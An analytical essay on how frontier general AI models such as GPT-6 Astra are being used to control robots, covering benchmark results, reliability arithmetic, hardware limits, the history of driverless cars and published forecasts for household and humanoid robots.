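The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argues that robotics has been "only weakly coupled" to frontier models, the most capable general AI models. Many robot models contain a small language and image model that interprets instructions and recognises objects. Small models already did this well enough, so a better one rarely helped. Progress depended mostly on data robotics companies collected themselves.

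Robot models also stayed small because they had to be fast. In 2023 Google trained language models of up to 55 billion parameters to output robot movements, but the largest could issue only one to three commands a second. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* notes that π0 has 3.3 billion parameters and needs 73 milliseconds to produce a second of movement. By comparison, frontier models probably have trillions.

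The Foundation thought this could change abruptly. Above some threshold of ability, general models might control robots directly or greatly improve how companies train robot models. In either case, scaling laws fitted to robot data would underestimate progress. The Foundation published this argument on 17 August 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 17 days later.

### Four routes from a better model to a better robot

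In direct control, the general model uses camera images to choose where the gripper should go next, and ordinary software works out how to turn the joints. After the movement, the model looks at new images and chooses again. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated kitchen tasks two months before Astra's release. The best general model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of them, while Understanding Robots gives 86% for the specialised model MolmoAct.

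A general model can also write a control program, which runs without waiting for the model. This matters most for legged robots. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while the general models they tested could issue one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Programs by the strongest models balanced a simulated four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, but no model got a fallen humanoid to stand up. *CaP-X*, a study of 12 models that write robot programs, found that they relied heavily on human-written routines for perception and movement. The models did worse without those routines, but letting them test and revise their programs made up for some of the loss.

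A general model used as a planner chooses what to do and leaves the movements to a separate motor model or set of routines. When Berman and colleagues let general models supervise MolmoAct, each lowered its success rate on familiar tasks, partly by overriding good movements. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do, the strongest models sometimes succeeded. In a more recent project, HomeBody, GPT-6 Astra directed a humanoid through two chores in a kitchen it had not seen. Astra chose among five skills, such as grasping and opening a drawer, and a laptop calculated the movements. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports that the robot stood still while Astra processed, and that its finger motors overheated with long use.

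The last route is faster research. In an Nvidia-led project called ENPIRE, coding agents wrote tests for success, chose training methods and ran experiments on real robots. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* reports success rates of up to 99% on tasks such as cutting a cable tie. The time needed to master sliding a T-shaped block into position fell from about five hours with one robot and agent to two hours with eight of each, a 2.5-fold speedup from eight times the equipment. All three coding agents tested solved that task in simulation, but two failed on the real robot. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that physical testing of this kind will limit how much AI can speed up robotics.

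These routes could produce different curves. When a general model controls, programs or plans for a robot, the robot can benefit from a better model on the day of its release, which would tend to produce jumps in ability. Faster research would instead increase the rate at which specialised robot models improve.

### GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control the robot directly in all 42 of RoboDojo's simulated tasks, with 50 attempts at each. Its average success rate was 22.5%, higher than that of any of the 40 specialised models on the leaderboard. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 0.9% with the same control software, so most of the difference between the two GPT results came from the model.

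The table compares Astra's success rates with those of DM0.5, then the best specialised model.

| Category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long-horizon | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra led in only two of the five categories. Without the open category, which uses unfamiliar instructions, DM0.5 would have led Astra by 23.7% to 20.4%. Astra also received a description of each task and its scoring stages, which the specialised models did not.

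In a task based on mahjong, Astra's difficulty was with handling the tiles, not understanding the task. It could identify the tile that matched its opponent's but failed all 50 attempts, while the best specialised model succeeded in 90% of its attempts. Astra also never managed to insert tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did in 59% of attempts. However, Astra succeeded in 40% of attempts at a task that involved solving an equation, while no specialised model ever completed it.

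Zhang and colleagues describe Astra's weakness as a lack of physical common sense about contact, force and collisions. They add that their results cannot separate this from the limits of the camera views and control software.

### The same model with better software

*JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-6 Astra and changed the software around it. The test covered all 42 RoboDojo tasks in 111 attempts. Astra's partial-credit score rose from 29.7 to 50.3, and its success rate roughly doubled to 43%.

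Some of the changes were simple. The original software discarded old images and ran each movement to the end, even when a bad plan swung the arm across the table. The new software kept the images and stopped each movement after at most 0.8 seconds so Astra could look again. Adding depth images, which show how far away things are, cut the number of times the gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16 over 42 attempts. The final version also let Astra calculate positions in code and make as many decisions as it needed.

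The precision score more than doubled, from 12.7 to 29.1, about level with the best specialised model's 28.3. That gain is uncertain because Wang and colleagues had at most 32 attempts at precision tasks for each version. At an intermediate stage, the precision score was 5.3 with low reasoning effort, 25.0 with medium and 17.2 with high, which looks more like chance than a real effect of reasoning. The overall gain is more reliable because it is based on more attempts.

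Robocurve, an independent evaluator, found a similar effect on physical robots. It asked Astra to stand three bottles upright using two versions of the control software. The newer version let Astra adjust the robot's speed and send several commands at once instead of waiting for another response after each one. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, gives these results:

| | Original software | Modified software |
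|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average AI cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

If the two versions were equally reliable, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The test covered only one task, though, and four minutes is still slow for standing up three bottles.

Better software can make a robot more expensive to run. On Nvidia's simulated RoboLab benchmark, Astra succeeded in 66.3% of attempts when it controlled the robot directly and 74.8% when it worked as a coding agent in one long session. According to unwire.hk's *OpenAI Disbands Its Robotics Team* (2026), the best specialised model on the leaderboard scored 51.0%. Using Astra as a coding agent instead of for direct control added 8.5 percentage points but raised the AI cost of each successful task from about $2 to $36.

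Robot performance can therefore jump when a better general model comes out, and again when engineers learn how to connect it to a robot. Gains of the second kind may soon run out. Wang and colleagues found that most of the remaining failures were specific to one task, such as a grasp that slipped or a plan that did not suit the arm, so no single software change would fix many of them.

### A humanoid that can add but cannot load a washing machine

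In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave nine general models control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Each model controlled the robot by writing and running code. It had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and programs it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts in new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. A separate controller kept the robot balanced, so the models did not have to work out how to walk from scratch.

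GPT-6.2 Astra came first. It scored 71.0 out of 100, including partial credit, and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 came second, scoring 57.5 and completing 43 attempts.

In every attempt, every model walked the robot to its goal in the warehouse without moving a package. GPT-6.2 Astra was also perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. The conveyor result suggests that the model can handle some precise placement as well as reasoning.

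The models did much worse at grasping. In 90 attempts to load a dish into a dishwasher, the nine models got only five dishes into the rack. None got any laundry into the washing machine. Whenever a model succeeded in moving a box to a shelf, the robot carried it pressed between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers. In a separate test, seven of the models broke a dish at least once, although they had been told it was fragile.

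The simulator may have caused some of these failures, since cloth is especially hard to simulate, but the pattern resembles Astra's first results on RoboDojo. General models can often work out what to do and move the robot to the right place, but they are much less reliable at holding things.

### Whether successive models form a trend

Artificial Analysis tested two releases from each of four model families under the same rules:

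| Earlier model | Score | Later model | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.1 | GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 20.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.5 | Gemini 4 Neon | 46.2 | 0.7 |

Three model families made large gains within months, while Google's hardly improved. Robocurve's physical test of putting a block in a bowl also shows rapid improvement. Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 5% of attempts, Fable 5.1 in 40% (8 of 20) and GPT-6 Astra in 95% (19 of 20). There is now little room for improvement on this test, but Astra succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts at one of Robocurve's harder tasks.

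RoboDojo scores have also risen. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded 64.9% of the time in November, nearly three times GPT-6 Astra's rate in September. But better software roughly doubled Astra's rate, so software may also explain part of the gap between the two models.

The evaluation company Playground combines results from many tests in an index. Its paper *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures progress as the leading model's odds of outscoring π0 on the same benchmark. These odds doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September 2026. Specialised robot models stayed on the slower trend, so general models caused most of the acceleration.

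Playground fits an exponential to the period since September, but its data look more like steps. The leader's odds stayed near 20 to 1 until November. Claude Fable 5.2 then raised them to 50 to 1, and GPT-6.2 Astra raised them to 104 to 1 eight days later, but two releases so close together are not enough to establish a growth rate.

The forecast depends heavily on which trend is extrapolated. On one set of especially hard tasks with real robots, the best general model finishes about one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground projects that in a year it would finish about nine in ten if progress continued at the pace since September, or about a quarter at the pace of the past two years.

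It is also unclear whether robots are benefiting from general progress or from training aimed at robots. Among 21 general models, those better at coding usually controlled robots better too, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, which makes its odds of outscoring a rival about nine times higher than predicted. Coding scores rose much more from Gemini 4 Argon to its successor, Carbon, than from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, yet the robot rating rose by only 70 points for Gemini, compared with 317 for Astra.

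Playground thinks AI companies have begun training their models specifically to use robots, although it cannot confirm this from public results. If so, future gains will depend on how much effort those companies put into robotics, and a model that gets better at coding will not necessarily get better at controlling robots. Alternatively, general ability may have passed the threshold that the Foundation for American Innovation proposed, above which direct control works. GPT-6 Astra scored only 6 points above its predecessor on the general intelligence index from Artificial Analysis (2026), but that modest gain could have been enough to cross the threshold. Large differences in robot performance between models with similar general scores favour the targeted training explanation, but both explanations could be true.

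### Planning or contact

Optimists think robots could already move fairly well and mainly lacked the ability to understand and plan. *Understanding Robots* says that specialised models produce plausible movements, but the small language models inside them may not be able to plan long jobs or cope with new settings. OpenAI dissolved its robotics team in November 2026 and moved the researchers into its main research group. Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026) reports that it did so because its general models had proved directly applicable to robots.

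Sceptics reply that physical contact with objects is the harder part. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that even picking up a Coke can is very difficult for a robot (*Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon*, 2026). *VICTR* (2026), a study of robot learning from examples, included a pilot test of GPT-6 Astra. Astra always identified the right objects and made purposeful progress, but specialised models were still better at carrying out the movements.

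Part of the problem is knowing exactly where things are, a step between planning and contact. Berman and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview a cursor to mark an object in the camera image and measure its distance. The model's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%, with no change to its planning or to the gripper. Depth images also brought gains on RoboDojo. This is encouraging for the optimists, because better cameras, software and spatial reasoning can all improve a robot's estimate of position. Precision is also improving. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, but the leader's odds then rose 21-fold in three months.

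Speed is a separate obstacle. When Generalist's GEN-1.5 had to put a block in a bowl covered with paper, it removed the paper without being told to. Robocurve found the next day that the general model Claude Opus 5 could also do the task, but in seven minutes instead of seven seconds. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports that 30 seconds of simulated walking required 250 responses from Astra. At an average of about 40 seconds each, that took nearly three hours. The simulation had to pause during each response, which is impossible when a real robot is catching a falling glass. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, therefore still sees a need for small specialised models on the robot itself.

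Missing sensors are harder to compensate for with a better model. Inference Magazine notes that a human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while one Unitree hand has 94 sensors. A reader replied that people can learn within hours to operate an unfamiliar robot remotely, so a capable enough AI should be able to do the same with existing hardware.

RoboDojo supports the reader's point for short tasks, since its physical robot arms were good enough for expert operators to succeed every time. But the tasks were chosen to be ones those arms could do. Remote operators would have to try a much wider range of tasks to show how far a better AI model could get with existing robot hands.

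## Whether demonstrations become dependable work

GPT-6 Astra's ten successes in a row with the bottles are weak evidence that a robot could work a whole shift, since a robot that fails one time in five would still succeed ten times in a row about 11% of the time. Employers also need to know what each failure costs and who has to fix it. Reliability therefore needs a separate forecast, and the best evidence for one comes from robots already at work and from driverless cars.

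### How errors multiply

Suppose a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps fail independently. The chance of completing the whole job is:

P = p^n

| Success on each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A robot that succeeds at 99% of steps will finish a 100-step job only 37% of the time. Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. With three nines, the robot would finish the same job about 90% of the time.

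The formula assumes every slip is final. A robot that notices and fixes 90% of its slips cuts a 1% failure rate to 0.1%, the same improvement as making a tenth as many slips. Epoch AI describes a one-hour uncut video in which a Figure humanoid sorted parcels with a claimed accuracy of 95%, sometimes struggling but recovering without long delays. A robot cannot recover from some mistakes, such as dropping a glass or burning a meal.

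Rare failures also take longer to find. Engineers will see about ten failures in 1,000 attempts if the failure rate is 1%, but they need about 100,000 attempts to see ten if the rate is 0.01%. A robot that handles 35 items an hour would make 1,000 attempts in a little over a day and 100,000 in about four months, working non-stop. A hundred such robots could make 100,000 attempts in a little over a day, but this only helps if they all do the same kind of work.

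### Where robots already work

Epoch AI's review, published in February 2026, sorted 14 tasks by how close autonomous robots were to doing them commercially.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Production | Picking and placing varied items in warehouses; underwater inspection |
| Pilot | Delivering food; carrying people around large buildings |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting parcels on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
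| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Eleven of these tasks mainly involve handling objects, and only warehouse picking had reached production. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robotic arm, moves goods in and out of storage at close to human speed. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers. In interviews with Epoch AI, roboticists estimated that reliability in such deployments is over 99%, and possibly 99.9%. Amazon makes Vulcan's task easier by keeping people out of its area and having staff deal with items the robot cannot handle.

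Robotic folding is in commercial use only for simple, uniform items. DYNA's robots folded 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients over three months, and 99% passed a quality check. That leaves about two rejects per client per day, which a worker could refold in about a minute.

Claims from factories are harder to check. The Chinese battery maker CATL reports 99% reliability and human speed for humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs. This would be impressive, because the connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag. In *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba*, the investment research firm Sacra counts 40 Figure 03 humanoids at BMW's Spartanburg plant. It adds that factory deployments by Figure, Tesla and others depend on remote operators to keep production lines moving. The number of robots is a poor guide to how much work they do by themselves without a count of how often the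 operators step in.

Understanding AI found that companies generally choose jobs that vary too much for conventional automation but little enough for current AI to handle. In a pharmacy warehouse in China, for example, a Galbot robot takes boxes off a shelf and drops them into a chute. In May 2026 it needed about 40 seconds per box, though Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast. Each new product required about five minutes of extra training.

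Setting up a robot also costs a lot. Historically, the purchase price has been well under half the total cost of deployment, so halving the price would cut the total by less than a quarter. Broader models could reduce the rest of the cost by making each new job quicker to set up, but engineers may then have to spend more time working out why a neural network failed.

None of the six household tasks in Epoch AI's review had reached the pilot stage. Figure's later trials in 30 unfamiliar homes had a 56% success rate, which is an advance in transferring skills to new settings but far from dependable service. The humanoid maker 1X planned to put robots into homes by the end of 2026, but excluded families with young children from its tests.

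### A month without a bad fold

A reliability forecast can start from DYNA's best-documented run, in which a robot worked for 24 hours without human help and folded just over 850 napkins, about 35 an hour. Its success rate was 99.4%, which implies roughly five bad folds, or about one every five hours.

A laundry might want no more than one bad fold in 600 working hours, or a month for a robot working 20 hours a day. The robot would fold about 21,000 napkins in that time and, at its present failure rate, spoil 126 of them. Its failure rate would have to fall by a factor of 126, which takes seven halvings.

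The robot will reach the target in 3.5 years if failures halve every six months, and in nearly 12 years if they halve every 20 months. Six months is slightly shorter than the seven-month doubling time that METR found for software horizons from 2019 to 2025, while 20 months matches its trend for Tesla's driver assistance. Nobody has published a series of failure rates for folding robots, so neither figure is based on them.

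The starting failure rate is also uncertain, because it is based on only five failures. A 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 1.4%, which would require between five and eight halvings. The halving time matters more, because it changes the answer by a factor of more than three.

Interruptions might matter more to the laundry than bad folds. The robot ran for 24 hours without one, but a robot that needs help every eight hours on average would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. Going from one interruption every eight hours to one every 600 would take a 75-fold improvement, though the robot may need hardly any improvement if it already needs help much less often than every eight hours.

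More varied laundry would take longer. Epoch AI reports that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of harder items such as jeans. A 25% failure rate is about 42 times DYNA's rate for napkins, so a jeans-folding robot's failure rate would have to halve more than five additional times. That would add almost three years at the faster pace and nine at the slower one.

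### Heat, falls and worn parts

Better AI models do not stop motors from overheating. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University built TWIST, a system in which a humanoid robot copies its operator's whole-body movements. The robot's motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes, especially when it crouched, and it shut down and collapsed if it ran for too long.

Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, has had similar trouble. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in July 2026 that a year or two earlier, a G1 carrying a box of a few kilograms could work for five minutes at most, then had to cool for 30 to 60. The newer version can work 5 to 15 minutes for every 10 minutes of rest. That raises the share of time it can work from about 8–14% to 33–60%, but it would still be idle for much of a shift. It is unclear whether other humanoids overheat as easily,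 according to Understanding AI, because Unitree keeps its prices low partly by using cheaper components.

Overheating is more dangerous in a robot with legs, because most legged humanoids must keep adjusting their balance and fall if their motors lose power. The usual safety measure for industrial robots, a red button that cuts the power, could make a humanoid fall on the person who pressed it. Agility Robotics keeps its working humanoids in enclosures away from people for now. Other companies put their robots on wheels, which keeps them stable without power but unable to climb stairs, or build lighter robots, which do less damage when they fall but can carry less.

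Some faults appear only after long use. A few of Agility's robots began to fall when they crouched, then worked normally once they stood up again. Engineers traced the problem to a circuit board in the leg that had flexed over time. Crouching eventually disconnected a cable, and straightening the leg pushed it back in. The fault took thousands of steps to develop, so a short demonstration would probably have missed it.

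Robots can be durable, though. The roboticist Rodney Brooks reports in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* and other posts on his blog that a Sawyer robot made by his former company worked for 35,236 hours, the equivalent of four years without a break, in an Oregon factory before its owner shut it down in late 2025. But Sawyer has no legs, and a single long-lived robot may be unusual.

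Software can also reduce the harm a fault causes. Skild has shown a control model that adapts when a motor jams or the robot loses part of a limb. The robot still needs repair, though, even if it can limp back to its charging station.

Hardware faults can limit a robot's reliability even if its software improves exponentially. Suppose the napkin robot's mechanical parts fail once every 500 hours on average, an invented figure. With a bad fold every five hours, hardware would cause only about 1% of failures. If the rate of bad folds halved seven times, the robot would spoil one napkin every 600 hours, but counting mechanical faults, it would fail about once every 270 hours. Perfect software would raise that only to 500 hours. Reliability would follow an S-shaped curve until engineers improved the parts.

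### What happened to driverless cars

The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins wrote in 2026 that robot manipulation "feels like it felt in 2015 in self-driving cars". In 2015, companies had working prototypes, and many people expected driverless cars to become common within about five years.

In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years. In August 2016 Ford promised a car with no steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing services by 2021 (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). Ford said in its press release that the vehicle would be "high-volume" (reproduced by Electrek, 2016).

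A month later John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. Lyft was already testing cars in San Francisco and Phoenix, and Uber was beginning to carry passengers in Pittsburgh (Krisher, 2016, in *Exec*). Zimmer also expected private car ownership to end by 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Lyft president predicts 'majority' of its rides will be in self-driving cars*.

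None of this happened on time. By 2026 people still could not buy a fully self-driving car. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary and an early leader in driverless taxis, suspended its service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. GM closed Cruise the following year.

Waymo, which grew out of Urmson's project, eventually built a service that works. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own analysis, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. The comparison covers only the places and conditions in which Waymo operates. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, according to the same article.

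Waymo has recently grown quickly. It served five major cities in 2025 by Brooks's count and 11 in 2026 by Understanding AI's, although the two may define a city's service differently. If the number kept doubling each year, it would pass 50 in 2029. A chart of cities served would show many years near zero followed by roughly exponential growth. Someone who saw only the early years could have wrongly concluded that driverless taxis would never work, just as Zimmer wrongly concluded that they were almost ready.

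Growth has also brought setbacks. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. On 4 July, its cars contributed to traffic jams that lasted several hours in San Francisco as crowds gathered for fireworks. Waymo paused freeway rides again in November, when California barred its cars from freeways because several had entered a construction closure.

Waymo's cars still depend on people. Customer service staff answer passengers' calls, remote staff give instructions when a car's software has low confidence in what to do, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but many sent requests for remote staff to confirm what to do. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

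The power cut exposed a weakness in forecasts that use only an average failure rate. Suppose a company has 1,000 robots that each need one minute of remote help every ten hours. If the requests are spread evenly, two people can handle them. If a power cut makes every robot ask for help within the same hour, the company will need 17 people. Warehouse and household robots could have the same problem after a faulty software update or a network failure.

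Robots may have an easier path than driverless cars because they can start with a narrow task. A folding robot can start with napkins at one laundry and add towels later, while a driverless taxi must deal with nearly everything that happens on its routes. But a general household robot would have to do many different jobs in places not designed for it. It would also need hands that work well and last for years, whereas driverless-car companies could start with ordinary cars that manufacturers had spent a century improving.

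### Brooks's ten-year rule

Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and has worked in robotics for about 50 years. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics* (2024), he set out a rule for how long robots take to reach the market. By his rule, a technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it becomes cheap and works 99.9% of the time, and each additional nine, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, takes another ten years.

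A new nine every ten years means that failures become ten times rarer each decade, or halve every three years. At that pace DYNA's robot would need about 21 years to reach one bad fold in 600 hours. Brooks's rule therefore implies exponential progress, but at a much slower rate than most optimists expect.

The rule comes from his experience rather than from a systematic count, and the length of the gap depends on which demonstration it is measured from. In an interview with Luckbox (2019), he put the gap between demonstration and practical product at 30 years, citing a car that drove itself on a German motorway in 1987. Measuring from DARPA's 2007 race for driverless cars in a mock city would give a much shorter gap.

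Folding has the same ambiguity. Robots at Berkeley folded laundry by 2011, about 15 years before DYNA's commercial results, which fits Brooks's rule. But Avigal and colleagues demonstrated fast, learned folding in 2022, less than four years before those results. Brooks's wording refers to demonstrations of the task, so 2011 is the fairer starting point for testing it. A forecaster who thinks learned control was a fresh start would count from 2022.

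Brooks has also underestimated hardware. He admits he did not foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase its Falcon 9 rocket launches, which by his figures grew 38% a year for eight years. Once a physical product works well and has customers, it can spread faster than his experience with robots would suggest.

The main reply to his rule is that some robots do not need 99.9% reliability. Epoch AI argues that speed and reliability on each task matter less in homes than in factories. A robot that takes 30 minutes to fold the laundry still saves its owner time. Epoch AI thinks a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at around $20,000, roughly the cost of two years of weekly visits from an American cleaner.

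This reply works only if most errors are harmless. A robot that does ten chores a day with 90% reliability will fail about once a day. If each failure is a badly folded shirt, the owner may not mind. But if one failure in 100 breaks something, the robot will break something three or four times a year. A falling humanoid could do much more harm. Brooks thinks customers are less forgiving than this reply implies. He says a robot "must appear to work every time it tries a task" to keep them happy.

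Ten years is therefore a reasonable starting estimate for general household robots and for humanoids working among people. It is probably too long for slow, stationary or wheeled robots doing jobs in which mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot.

### Forecasts that were too low

Recent forecasts about AI in general have underestimated progress, the opposite mistake from the car forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but also expected slower progress than occurred.

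Todd was more optimistic than most and still guessed too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although nobody had formally validated the result by late October.

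Not every forecast was too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey whose median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecasts for two of the other benchmarks were also fairly close, while the one for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. "Almost everyone" is a slight exaggeration, but the errors Todd found were mostly underestimates.

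Company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Todd says that events they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. In 2025, Levine's median estimate for a robot that could run a household was five years. If that also takes one to three times as long as expected, the robot would arrive between 2030 and 2040. This range is optimistic for robotics, since Zimmer's five-year forecast about Lyft had still not come true after ten years.

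AI sales, like AI capabilities, have grown faster than expected, so people do not always overestimate how soon others will use AI. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. But an AI company can offer a better model to its existing customers on the day it comes out, while a robot company has to build, install and repair machines and show that they will not hurt anyone. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

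Todd's record is the better guide to what robots will manage in short tests, especially if general AI models continue to help. Holson made the same kind of error, as Physical Intelligence completed most of his first list much sooner than he expected. The driverless-car record is more relevant to when robots will work unattended among people, because most of the delay in driverless cars came from rare situations, safety and the cost of running a fleet. Robots in fenced-off areas of warehouses and factories avoid many of those problems and should come into use sooner.

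Some robotics forecasts have also been too optimistic. In *The One Nine Thesis*, Rintamaki (2026) thought that robots could handle objects at human speed with 90% general reliability in the real world by the end of 2026. Figure's 56% in unfamiliar homes is well short of 90%, and robots controlled by general AI models are far slower than people.

Bank of America's forecast of humanoid shipments also looks too high for 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the bank expected 90,000 that year and 1.2 million in 2030. Counterpoint counted about 38,000 in the first nine months, so companies would have to ship about 52,000 in the fourth quarter to reach 90,000, more than three times as many as in the third. The two organisations may count humanoids differently, but that probably doesn't fully explain such a large gap.

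### Current forecasts for robots

When Denain and Rivière published their study of robot production in April 2026, Epoch AI also released a set of robotics questions with Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. One is about when robots will be able to build a small house. Metaculus also hosts older questions on robots, such as one about reliable household robots (Metaculus, 2024), and related ones such as *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*.

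| Event | Median forecast | Date of forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's humanoid goes on sale to US consumers | May 2029 | October 2025 | 161 |
| Commercially available robots can build a personal computer on their own | August 2030 | June 2026 | 19 |
| Someone develops a reliable, general household robot | August 2032 | October 2025 | 53 |
| General-purpose robots can build a small house on their own | August 2032 | December 2026 | 16 |

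The dates are imprecise. For the household robot, Metaculus's range is April 2029 to June 2038. Several questions also have few forecasters, so one or two new predictions could move the median noticeably. The date for the personal computer task is fairly optimistic, since Epoch AI found in February 2026 that no robot had attempted the full task. Robots had plugged cables into exposed ports but not inside a cramped case.

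In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks* gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn from video would sell for under $20,000. An earlier copy of the question shows about 42% in October 2025. The rise probably reflects falling prices and better learning from video. A robot could meet those conditions and still fail too often to be useful, so the forecast is only weak evidence about dependable work.

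Opinion about reliable household robots, however, became less optimistic during 2025. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, the probability for *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?* fell from 67% in January to 49% in December. Both figures predate the results with GPT-6 Astra and Helix 2.5, so traders may since have become more optimistic.

Forecasts of humanoid robot sales from Metaculus and Bank of America are hard to reconcile. As of October 2025, the 23 forecasters in Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected sales of 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031. Bank of America expects shipments for all purposes to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, which would total about 2.4 million over those five years if they grew at a steady rate. Reaching the Metaculus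 figure would therefore require much faster growth than the bank expects, mostly in homes, where robots are least reliable.

The newer Epoch AI questions also cover investment and household use. In December 2026, forecasters gave an 80% chance that some organisation or government would launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031. Another question lists several criteria for widespread use of robots in American homes before 2033. On average, the 18 forecasters expected robots to meet 3.77 of them.

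Brooks is much more pessimistic than most of these forecasters. He predicts that the dexterity of robots in commercial use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, and that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to work close to people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical systems. The first prediction will be hard to score because he gives no measure of dexterity. He also predicts that a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its stairs and clutter, will not be available as an expensive product before 2030 or as an affordable one before 2035. In mid-2026 he thought even those dates might be too early, because nobody had yet demonstrated such a robot in a laboratory.
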